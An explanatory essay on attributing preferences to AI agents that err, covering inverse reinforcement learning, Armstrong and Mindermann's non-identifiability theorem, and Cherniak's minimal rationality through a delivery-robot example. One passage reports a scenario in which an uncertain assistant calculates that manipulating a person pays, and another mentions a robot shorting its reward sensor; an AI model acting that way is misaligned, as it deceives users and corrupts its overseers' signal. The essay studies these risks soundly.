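# Modelling the preferences of AI agents that do not act optimally

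## What it means to attribute preferences to an agent that makes mistakes

To attribute a preference to an agent is to claim that the agent ranks one thing above another. Economists make such claims about shoppers, and computer scientists make them about people and, increasingly, about the machines they train. The evidence is mostly what the agent chose when it could have had something else. But agents do not always choose what they rank highest. People forget things and give in to temptation, and a machine can have an out-of-date map or too little time to compute. Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour therefore also needs to account for the agent's mistakes.

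A delivery robot carries parcels from a depot to a shop. The route through an alley takes six minutes and the canal road takes nine, but the robot takes the canal road every morning. It may prefer the canal road, perhaps because its designers rewarded it for keeping to wide pavements. It may wrongly believe that the gate in the alley is still locked. It may be unable to plan the alley route, because its software searches only routes of up to three turns and the alley needs five. Or it may set out for the alley each morning and miss the turning because a worn wheel pulls it to one side. The robot prefers the canal road only in the first case. In the other three, it would rather arrive sooner, but a false belief, a weak planner or an error in execution stops it. The repeated detour counts against an occasional error, since a wheel that pulls one morning in ten would still let the robot take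 the alley on most days. However, a permanent fault can produce the same detour every day.

People give similar explanations when they see someone take a detour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed 40 people a drawing of an agent that took a longer route to a vegetarian cafe, past a noodle shop that had closed. They asked the participants to explain the route without telling them what the agent knew or liked. Some wrote that the agent had wanted noodles and did not know the shop was closed. Another explanation was that it was avoiding a donut store on the shorter route, where it would have given in to temptation. Explanations based on false beliefs or preferences ranked above those based on temptation.

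### Preference and choice

A preference is an agent's ranking of outcomes or options, and it may differ from what the agent chooses when it makes a mistake. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four uses of the word: what an agent enjoys more, what it judges better, what it gives an advantage to (as in racial preferences in admissions), and what it chooses when it knows that it faces the choice. He argues that economists mostly mean, and should mean, a judgement that takes into account every consideration the agent finds relevant. He writes that such a judgement settles the choice "unless there is a blunder in execution".

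In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to drop the mental ranking and define preference by choice alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), his proposal was highly influential at the time, but economists have largely not followed him. His definition has a clear drawback for agents that make mistakes, because it implies that a robot that takes the canal road prefers that road whatever the state of its wheel, and that no agent can ever choose against its preferences. Hausman's version of the choice concept allows for some mistakes, because it requires that the agent know what it is choosing between. A robot that thinks the gate is locked does not know that the alley is available, so its detour is not evidence of how it ranks the two routes.

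### From a ranking to behaviour

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a higher number means more preferred. If the robot ranks a six-minute trip above a nine-minute trip, the numbers −6 and −9 represent that ranking, and so do 2 and 1. The sizes of the gaps start to matter once outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that the robot has to turn back and go round if it finds the gate locked, which makes seventeen minutes in all. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that action:

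EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

If the robot's utility is minus the trip time in minutes, and p is its probability that the gate is open, then the alley has an expected utility of −6p − 17(1 − p), or 11p − 17, and the canal road has −9. The alley is better when p is above 8/11, about 0.73. A robot that sets p at 0.5 expects −11.5 from the alley, so given its beliefs it is right to take the canal road, even though it prefers short trips and the gate is open.

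A trip is a series of choices, one at each corner. Computer scientists describe such a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the corners where the robot can be), a set of actions (turn left, go straight on) and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns numbers to states and actions, say −1 for each minute on the road and +20 for handing over the parcel, and the observer models the agent as pursuing a high total over time. The total is 14 for the alley and 11 for the canal road.

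Many models also discount later rewards by multiplying them by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9 per minute, the delivery's reward of 20 is worth 10.6 when it is six minutes away and 7.7 when it is nine minutes away. People often discount the first steps of delay more steeply than later ones. In the standard example, which Evans and colleagues repeat, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, that person takes the $100. Such an agent makes plans that it later abandons, so temptation counts as a failure of planning.

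A policy is the rule, possibly random, that determines what an agent does in each situation, such as turning towards the canal at the depot gate. A planner maps a reward function to a policy, and it contains all of the agent's competence and bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a planner paired with a reward function. With a reward of −1 a minute, a planner that searches every route produces a policy that takes the alley, while a planner that stops at three turns produces one that takes the canal road. The thorough planner also produces the canal road policy if the reward is for wide pavements. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer who knows the policy completely still cannot determine from behaviour alone which pair is correct.

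Whether an action is a mistake can depend on what other agents do. A best response is an action that maximises an agent's expected utility given the other agents' actions. If a second robot comes down the alley at the same hour, and squeezing past it adds eight minutes, the alley takes fourteen minutes and the canal road is the best response. An observer who had not noticed the second robot would record the choice of the canal road as a mistake.

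Whether the three-turn search is a mistake depends on the standard of rationality. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, describe four that AI researchers use. A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility with every action. A calculatively rational agent would eventually find the best action, though perhaps after the parcel was due. A boundedly rational agent settles for the first option that is good enough. A boundedly optimal agent does at least as well as any other agent with the same computing resources. If no program could search five turns on the robot's processor before it has to leave, taking the canal road falls short of perfect rationality but is consistent with bounded optimality. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also point out that language models, which are trained to produce text, can look irrational because people evaluate them by measures that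 differ from their training goals. Similarly, a robot trained to avoid collisions will look like a poor navigator to someone who measures only travel time.

### What an attribution is for

Cherniak (1981) writes in *Minimal Rationality* that "the value of an idealization is always relative to a set of goals", and the same holds for an attributed preference. His own concern is prediction. In his example, Sherlock Holmes wants to find a hidden photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and watches where his opponent runs. Holmes can predict that his opponent will run to the photograph because the opponent wants to keep it and believes that fire would destroy it.

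A wrong explanation of the robot's detour can still predict its behaviour as long as circumstances stay the same. All four explanations predict that the robot will take the canal road tomorrow, but their predictions differ when something changes. If the robot is told that the gate is open, it will switch to the alley only if a false belief caused the detour. If the canal road floods, a record of the robot's past turns is of little use, whereas a reward function still ranks the remaining routes. Armstrong and Mindermann give this transfer to new environments as one reason to infer a reward function instead of copying a policy.

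Someone who wants to give weight to what the agent wants can tolerate much less error, because a model can predict the agent's choices well and still get its preference ranking backwards. Evans and colleagues describe a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could correctly predict that this person will smoke tomorrow, but an assistant that mistook that prediction for a preference would keep supplying cigarettes. With language models, it is also unclear whose ranking is being modelled. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a study of how such models choose between pairs of options, warns that a model may be playing a persona and answering as it predicts that persona would.

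An auditor of a trained system looks for particular dispositions. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent extreme suffering from advanced AI, Taylor proposes identifying the properties that make AI systems more likely to contribute to such suffering through conflict, designing measurements of those properties, and running them on current systems. Average accuracy matters less to an auditor than to a forecaster. A model that correctly predicts what the robot will do on 99 trips out of 100 is inadequate for an audit if the trip it gets wrong is the one on which the robot drives into a crowd, so an auditor will accept more false alarms than a forecaster would.

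In bargaining, the strength of a preference matters as well as its direction. Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) models two countries that dispute a territory worth d to each. If they fight, the first country wins with probability p and fighting reduces each side's payoff by c, so a fight is worth pd − c to the first country and (1 − p)d − c to the second. If d is 100, p is 0.6 and c is 10, a fight is worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, and both do better with any lottery that gives the first country the territory with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. But if fighting would reduce the first country's payoff by only 2 and its rival still believes the figure is 10, the rival may offer a lottery at 0.52, expecting it to be accepted. The first country refuses because a fight is worth 58 to it, so an error of eight points in one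 estimate is enough to lose the settlement. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* accordingly include building expertise in measuring how AI systems behave in negotiations.

### Three approaches

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, so it has to assume some link between the two. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most IRL algorithms assume that the agent acts optimally, that it is noisily rational, or that it maximises causal entropy (roughly, that it pursues reward while keeping its actions as varied as it can). A noisily rational agent chooses better options more often, so it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. IRL returns a reward function or a probability distribution over reward functions, sometimes with an estimate of how noisy the agent is.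 The simplest versions rely on the rational actor model, which Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, summarises as stable rewards, exponential discounting and optimal plans. Later work relaxes these assumptions. Evans and colleagues infer false beliefs and time inconsistency along with preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the agent already acts well. A robot in its first weeks on a new round, for example, would not. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that in other cases no guarantees are possible.

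Utility representations in the style of the statistician Leonard Savage start from choices between acts, where an act fixes an outcome for every state of the world. For example, "take the alley" yields six minutes if the gate is open and seventeen if it is locked. The approach assumes that the agent's choices satisfy certain axioms and relies on a representation theorem, which proves that choices satisfy those axioms if and only if they can be described as maximising some function. Savage's function is expected utility, so the method either gives a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, or shows that no such pair fits. It does not separate mistakes from preferences. A robot whose wheel pulls it off course every time can satisfy the axioms and be assigned a preference for the canal road, while one whose wheel pulls only now and then fails them. *Beyond Preferences in AI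 Alignment* (2024) raises a different objection, that utility numbers leave out the possibility that some values are incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids of Giza would be preferable to the extinction of the giant panda. A single utility function has to rank the two or declare them equal, because any two numbers can be compared.

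Minimal rationality is a much weaker condition, and we can infer much less from it. Cherniak requires an agent with given beliefs and desires to attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that those beliefs and desires make appropriate. He doesn't require all of them because no creature with finite time and memory could comply, but he requires some because attributing beliefs and desires would otherwise predict nothing. The condition only lets us judge whether it is admissible to describe an agent as having beliefs and desires, and it yields no numbers. Clifton warns that evolutionary training may produce agents whose many decision rules do not fit easily into a utility function, and the condition is of some use for such agents.

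### The order of work

An observer attributing preferences to the robot should first check that those preferences affect its behaviour. If the robot wants to arrive sooner, it should sometimes act accordingly, perhaps by cutting a corner on another street or starting promptly. If it never does, there is nothing yet to measure. The observer should then check whether the robot's choices are consistent. If the robot takes the alley over the canal road, the canal road over the high street, and the high street over the alley, no utility function fits that cycle, and the observer has to decide whether it belongs to the robot's ranking or to its errors. It is worth choosing and fitting an error model only after these checks. The fitted model estimates how much the robot values a saved minute and how often it makes mistakes.

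We still need to check the result against behaviour that was not used in the fitting. This is easy for the robot. We can tell it that the gate is open, let it search five turns, and mend the wheel, and see which of these changes brings it into the alley. If it keeps to the canal road after all three, the most likely explanation is that it prefers wide pavements, unless it has a fault that nobody has thought to test.

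## Why choices alone do not separate preferences from mistakes

The tests on the delivery robot work only if we assume that news about the gate changes what the robot believes and not what it wants. If we tell the robot that the gate is open and it switches to the alley, we conclude that a false belief caused the detour. But a robot that likes the canal road until somebody mentions the gate, and likes the alley from then on, would behave in the same way. We therefore cannot confirm the assumption from the robot's movements. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this difficulty is general.

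### Many explanations for one policy

The observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, so it would learn nothing by watching for longer. A planner p turns a reward function R, with rewards between −1 and 1, into a policy p(R). The pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's policy π if p(R) = π, and the observer must choose among the compatible pairs.

Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof is simply to let the planner output π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. A robot on the canal road may want to arrive sooner, arrive later or fall into the canal, as long as its planner is incompetent in a way that turns that goal into the behaviour we observe.

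As an example of such pairs, suppose that the robot has two states, at the depot and at the shop, and two actions, taking the alley and taking the canal road. It goes out by the canal road and comes back by the alley. A sensible explanation is that it wants short trips but wrongly believes that the gate is locked in the morning. Its reward would then be −0.6 for the alley's six minutes and −0.9 for the canal road's nine. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other pairs that exist for every policy, which they call degenerate.

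| Planner | Rewards at the depot | Rewards at the shop | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: gives the same output for every reward function | alley 0, canal 0 | alley 0, canal 0 | canal out, alley back |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | alley 0, canal 1 | alley 1, canal 0 | canal out, alley back |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | alley 0, canal −1 | alley −1, canal 0 | canal out, alley back |

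The greedy planner's reward function assigns 1 to whatever the robot did and 0 to anything else, and the anti-greedy planner's is the negative of that. All three pairs reproduce the robot's behaviour exactly, but the indifferent robot wants nothing, the greedy one gets what it wants on every trip, and the anti-greedy one never does. Cherniak's minimal rationality would exclude the anti-greedy robot because it attempts none of the actions its desires make appropriate.

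We can reverse the sensible explanation in the same way. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that, given a reward function R, produces the policy p would produce given −R. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), the original policy. So the robot may want long trips, with a reward of 0.6 for the alley and 0.9 for the canal road, while its planner always picks the shortest route it believes is open.

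### What a wrong explanation can cost

Regret measures how far a policy falls short. If V^π_R(s) is the total reward that policy π can expect from state s under reward function R, and V*_R(s) is the highest total that any policy can expect, then

Reg(π, R)(s) = V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s)

The amount of error we find in the robot depends entirely on which pair we choose. If the robot wants short trips, its round trip earns −1.5 when −1.2 was possible, so its regret is 0.3. Its regret is 0 under both the zero reward and the reward for doing whatever it did. Under the anti-greedy pair's reward function, it earns −2 when it could have earned 0, so its regret is 2.

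Now suppose that a dispatcher has to choose routes for the robot without knowing what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give a lower bound on the dispatcher's worst case:

max over R of Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)(s)

Whatever policy the dispatcher follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies reward signals that may be wrong. In one of its examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. That reading may be false, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reading for cakes may be the false one.

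The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and pairs each reward function R with its mirror image, 1 − R. A policy that earns G over t steps under R earns t − G under the mirror image. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals available under R. The policy's regret is M − G under R and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m under the mirror image. These add up to M − m, so at least one is half of M − m or more. Since M − m is the largest regret possible under R, choosing the R that maximizes it gives the bound.

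For a round trip with a reward of 1 for the alley and 0 for the canal road, M is 2 and m is 0. A dispatcher who always picks the alley has a regret of 0 under this reward function and 2 if the rewards are swapped. A dispatcher who tosses a fair coin at each end expects to earn 1 in either case, so the expected regret is 1, and no one can guarantee a lower one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example, in which only one of two states has a reward and no policy does better than alternating between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

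The bound applies only to the worst case when every reward function is possible, so it is weaker than it sounds. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, since a signal that may be wrong in any way has no connection with the true reward. A NIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, which the conference published in 2018, thought their version added little to this theorem and advised them to put more emphasis on their result about simplicity.

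An appendix to the paper describes a more specific danger, which is that an assistant unsure of what people want may gain by manipulating them. Suppose a person sees a manipulative advertisement and buys the product. One compatible pair describes a rational buyer who now wants the product, and another describes a buyer whose wants have not changed and whom the advertisement has pushed into a bad choice. Suppose also that serving the person's original wants is worth 10, and that the assistant assigns a 1% probability to the idea that people truly want whatever it makes them pursue. It can make this person pursue something worth 100 if that idea is true and 9.5 if the person's original wants are the true ones. Manipulation then has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, which is more than 10, so the assistant manipulates the person.

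### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, does not rule out the degenerate pairs, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these pairs are close to the simplest that fit the agent's choices. They measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a given programming language, that outputs a description of the pair.

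The proof starts from the simplest pair of planner and reward function compatible with the policy. A program that outputs this pair needs only a short addition, which applies the planner to the reward function, to output the policy. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. A program that outputs the policy also needs only a short addition to output each degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, the addition wraps the policy in a planner that ignores its input and supplies a reward of zero. For the greedy pair, it supplies a rule that returns 1 when an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise, and a loop that finds the largest value. The anti-greedy pair needs two more minus signs.

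If these additions never exceed c bits, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the simplest pair. For example, if the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits and c is 50, no degenerate pair takes more than 10,050 bits. Any pair (p, R) and its negation (−p, −R) also differ by at most c bits, because a program can turn either into the other by adding minus signs.

How much this shows depends on the size of c. A standard way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, so an explanation that needs 50 more bits is about 10¹⁵ times less likely. The NIPS reviewer objected that the corresponding constant in the submitted version could be large, and asked for an upper bound. The published version gives no number and only requires a c that seems "intuitively low enough". A pair and its negation may differ by only a few bits, but which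 one is simpler could depend on whether the programming language has a shorter command for finding a maximum or a minimum, which is a poor reason to attribute one set of preferences to a robot rather than the opposite.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length penalises the greedy pair, which has to run the policy once for every action it compares, but the indifferent pair takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself and still scores well. The other two pairs also score well if planners can read a reward function's source code, because the planner can then recognise the policy in it and run it directly. Limiting only the planner's complexity does not exclude the greedy pair, nor does limiting only the reward function's complexity exclude the indifferent one. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs but not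 mixtures of them, such as a robot that is indifferent at the depot and greedy at the shop.

### The part of the argument that is not proved

None of this shows that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. If it were the simplest compatible pair, we might still be able to identify it using Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is not close to the simplest, and they describe their arguments as mostly qualitative.

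They first argue that a sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. This effect, known as anchoring, seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include such differences, whereas the greedy pair implies that nobody ever makes a mistake. But the policy already includes these differences, because it specifies what each person would pay after seeing each number. The sensible pair can therefore be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce the policy.

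Their second argument is that judgements about rationality depend on who makes them. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles that often leads people to violate expected utility theory. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair of planner and reward function therefore contains information about the judge that the policy lacks. This is a better argument, but extra information does not always require a longer program. The shortest program for a policy may already compute a planner and a reward function, in which case outputting them as well adds little to its length. If a thousand equally short programs produce the policy, picking out one of them takes about ten more bits.

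They also point out that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one, which they call indicative but not a proof. Physicists have no complete theory either, and they still trust simplicity as a guide. Physics also has degenerate theories, such as one that starts from empty space and has laws that list everything that happens. But such a theory would still serve someone who only wants correct predictions, whereas a degenerate pair would mislead anyone trying to help the agent, even if it predicted every action correctly.

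The conjecture seems more plausible for people than for simple robots. A brain may contain nothing that corresponds to a separate reward function. But the robot's software may well add up minutes and search for the route with the lowest total, and that software may be the shortest program for the robot's behaviour. Even then, the negation of the sensible pair would be almost as simple.

### The milder ambiguities of ordinary IRL

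Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also leaves the reward function partly undetermined, but its assumption of a known planner makes the problem much easier. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study agents that always act optimally. They distinguish representational unidentifiability, which comes from how we write rewards down, from experimental unidentifiability, which comes from having observed too little of the agent's behaviour.

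Representational unidentifiability is mostly harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every reward, never changes which policy is optimal. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because we can subtract 1 from each and divide by 3. The special case of a constant reward function makes every policy optimal, so no experiment can exclude it. Amin and Singh exclude it by assuming that the agent cares about something.

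More experiments can remove experimental unidentifiability. In one maze, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y. When the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which gives some idea of how the two rewards compare.

If the experimenter can design any environment, a short series of experiments is enough to find the agent's rewards. The agent first chooses between staying in one state and moving to another, for many pairs of states at once. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, so four experiments find it among 16, and the same method finds the worst. The agent then chooses between staying in each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjusting the odds until the agent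 switches gives that state's reward to any desired precision. For d states and an error of at most ε, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε). When Amin and Singh simulated mazes with a maximum reward of 10, the best method that used a single maze had an error above 5.

Some ambiguity remains even if the agent is noisily rational. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour in a fixed environment determines such an agent's reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential", however rich the data. For example, if we gave the robot five points for reaching a bridge and took them back when it left, with an adjustment for discounting, its behaviour would not change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites work that reduces this kind of ambiguity by combining several environments, as well as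 work on the errors caused by assuming the wrong planner.

Economists face the same problem when they model dynamic discrete choice, in which people make a series of decisions over time. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), choices fix only the differences between the values of actions, and one solution is to assume the reward of one action in each state. The robot has two actions at each of two ends, and so four rewards. Assuming one at each end leaves two unknown. If the robot's choices are noisy, its probabilities of taking the alley at the depot and at the shop are just enough to determine those two. Another common assumption in this literature is that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. For the robot, that would rule out a false belief about the gate before anyone looked at the data.

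The remaining ambiguity matters only for some uses. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that two reward functions can produce the same behaviour in the observed agent but have different optimal policies for an agent that discounts the future differently. But all these results assume that the planner is known. If it isn't, the degenerate pairs will fit the agent's behaviour in every maze, however many the experimenter adds.

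### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions that cannot come from observation alone. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

The robot's return trip shows how much depends on such an assumption. Suppose that the robot is equally likely to want short trips or long ones. Whichever it wants, its planner has a probability q of always picking the route it likes more and a probability 1 − q of always picking the one it likes less. The robot comes back by the alley, which has probability q if it wants short trips and 1 − q if it wants long ones, so the probability that it wants short trips is now q. It is still q after a thousand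 trips, because a competent robot that wants short trips and an incompetent one that wants long trips would both take the alley every time. An observer who starts out 99% sure that the robot is competent ends up 99% sure that it wants short trips, entirely because of that starting assumption.

A few assumptions may be enough to separate preferences from biases. Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, writes that the result does not rule out learning about preferences. In his optimistic scenario, people label some examples for a learning algorithm, such as "the anchoring bias, as illustrated in this scenario, is a bias". The algorithm uses these to work out roughly what a preference is, and can then learn much more from psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction. Without the labels, it could treat the text as just more behaviour, as a listener might discount a dishonest politician's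 speech. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. He argues that anchoring, for instance, is formally very close to a taste, so an algorithm might classify it correctly in the labelled examples and wrongly everywhere else.

One reply to the theorem is that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Their agreement is evidence that workable assumptions exist, but a machine still needs a source for them. It could try to copy the part of the human mind that interprets other people, but Armstrong points out that it might need the same assumptions to find that part. People's shared assumptions developed for judging other people, so agreement about a robot or a language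 model is weaker evidence that the assumptions work there.

Comparing what people do with what they approve of may reduce the number of assumptions needed. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests that preferences affect both, while many biases affect them differently. For example, people discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences. A smoker's disapproval of their own smoking would then be a reason to treat it as a mistake. This still assumes that differences between actions and approval come from bias, and Martin accepts that some labelling would remain necessary.

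A different choice of programming language could also make Occam's razor give the right answer. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language, and someone could design one in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The objection is therefore correct, but it does not help the observer much, because the designer would already have to know which pair is sensible and would be writing that normative assumption into the language.

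Evidence about how an agent works inside is more promising, because the theorem assumes that the observer knows only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. She loses only if Bob has the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that she will lose. She makes the same call in both cases, even though her preferences are opposite.

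If we could read the procedure that Alice follows, we could tell these cases apart. In one case, the procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. This works only if a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance, which is hard to establish for a brain. It is easier for the delivery robot, whose engineers can check whether its map marks the gate as locked, whether its search stops at three turns, and whether it scores routes by travel time or pavement width. They still have to assume that these scores represent the robot's preferences and that the three-turn limit is a flaw in its planning, but they have much better grounds for this than an observer who has only watched it drive.

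## Setting the minimum rationality an attribution requires

An observer who has only watched the delivery robot drive has to assume something about how competent it is. Cherniak's minimal rationality is a modest assumption of this kind, and he defends it by ruling out both requiring perfect rationality and requiring none.

### Between no rationality and perfect rationality

The weakest option is to require no rationality at all. Cherniak's example is the assent theory of belief, under which an agent believes exactly what it would affirm. Suppose the robot announces through a speaker that it wants to arrive early. If we judged desires the same way, the robot would want to arrive early even if it drove in circles all morning. We could not use this attribution to predict the robot's route, or use the route as evidence against the attribution.

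At the other extreme, we could require an agent to take every apparently appropriate action, meaning every action that would tend to satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. No agent with limited time and memory could do this. An agent that did would find most of mathematics trivial. Many people have wanted all their lives to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, follows from the accepted axioms of arithmetic. They have not worked it out, but we don't conclude that they reject the axioms. Cherniak adds that even trying to meet this condition would be irrational, because an agent that checked every action would have no time for anything urgent.

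We do predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires, so Cherniak concludes that we must be using a condition between these extremes, which requires an agent to attempt some of the apparently appropriate actions. He also requires what he calls negative rationality, meaning that the agent must not attempt too many inappropriate actions. Without this second requirement, an agent that acted at random would eventually qualify as having any desires we chose to attribute to it. If the robot tossed a coin at the depot each morning to choose between the alley and the canal road, the chance that it would take the alley at least once in ten mornings would be 1,023 in 1,024, and the chance for the canal road would be the same. It would therefore almost certainly attempt some actions appropriate to wanting short trips and some appropriate to wanting long ones, but about half of its choices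 would be inappropriate whichever desire we attributed to it.

Acting appropriately also takes some reasoning. Cherniak's minimal inference condition is that the agent would make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that its beliefs and desires make useful. He describes a person below a dam who wants to live and believes that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that anyone below the dam will drown. Someone who could never put these beliefs together would not conclude that the dam was about to break, and so could not flee for that reason. If none of a person's supposed beliefs ever led to a useful conclusion, we would have no grounds for attributing them. The inferences must be useful as well as sound, since an agent that only ever inferred "p and p" from "p" would make no errors but would never conclude that it should flee.

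Each of these conditions is necessary, so a system that fails any of them does not have the preferences we attributed to it. Cherniak does not claim that every system that meets them all has preferences.

### Stronger forms of charity

Other philosophers have required more. Cherniak quotes Donald Davidson, who held that to attribute attitudes at all we must find "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in an agent's behaviour, beliefs and desires. Davidson also doubted that anything could convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a at the same time. If he is right, a robot whose choices among its three roads form a cycle has no ranking for us to discover. Cherniak replies that people's inconsistent preferences are often the best explanation of what they say and do. Inconsistency is also easy to explain, because people recall different beliefs in different situations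 and may never compare them. Cherniak's position is more useful for studying agents that err, because Davidson's would exclude many of the cases that need explaining.

Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), describes attribution as a strategy for prediction. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purposes, and predict that it will act on them. We start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards when needed. Cherniak objects to Dennett's earlier claim that our grounds for attributing any beliefs weaken as we uncover irrationality. Failing to make a practically impossible inference does not count against an agent at all. Similarly, the robot may want to arrive sooner even if its limited search never finds the route through the alley.

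David Lewis, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), asked how the physical facts about a person could determine what that person believes, desires and means. Two of his constraints are that the attributed beliefs and desires should make sense of the person's behaviour, and that they should be reasonable given the person's history and evidence. Cherniak's conditions resemble the first constraint but include nothing like the second, so they permit very strange beliefs and desires as long as the agent acts on them.

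### Applying the conditions to the degenerate pairs

Cherniak wrote long before Armstrong and Mindermann described their degenerate pairs of planner and reward function, so what follows applies his conditions but is not his own result. The robot again goes out by the canal road and returns by the alley.

The conditions exclude the anti-greedy pair because the robot never does what that pair's reward function makes appropriate. They also exclude the reversed version of the sensible explanation, in which the robot wants long trips. Such a robot would come back by the canal road, which takes nine minutes instead of six, and would set out through the alley, because it believes that the gate is locked and that the trip would take seventeen minutes. By requiring minimal rationality, we can therefore tell whether the robot prefers short or long trips, which we could not do by preferring simple explanations.

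However, whether an action is appropriate depends on what the agent believes. The anti-greedy pair passes if we add that the robot mistakes each road for the other, because it then intends to take the alley whenever it takes the canal road. Cherniak cannot exclude false beliefs in general, since real agents have them. But Lewis's second constraint excludes this one, because a robot with a working camera and a map has had plenty of evidence about which road is which.

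A robot with zero reward everywhere satisfies the conditions only vacuously. No action would satisfy its desires better than any other, so none is appropriate or inappropriate. We also can't predict anything from the attribution, because the indifferent planner alone determines the route. Cherniak makes the same complaint about the assent theory. We should keep this pair of planner and reward as a candidate, because some machines have no preferences, but choosing it means saying that this robot has none.

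The greedy pair, which rewards the robot for whatever it did, satisfies every condition, even the ideal one, because the robot always does what this reward function makes appropriate and never does anything else. To exclude this pair, we need to require that we can specify the agent's desires independently of the actions they are meant to explain. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use the example of an apple that supposedly falls because it wants to reach the ground. We can tell when the apple wants this only by watching it fall, so the desire adds nothing to our predictions. But if we attribute a desire for short trips to the robot, we can measure the roads and predict which one it will take before it sets out.

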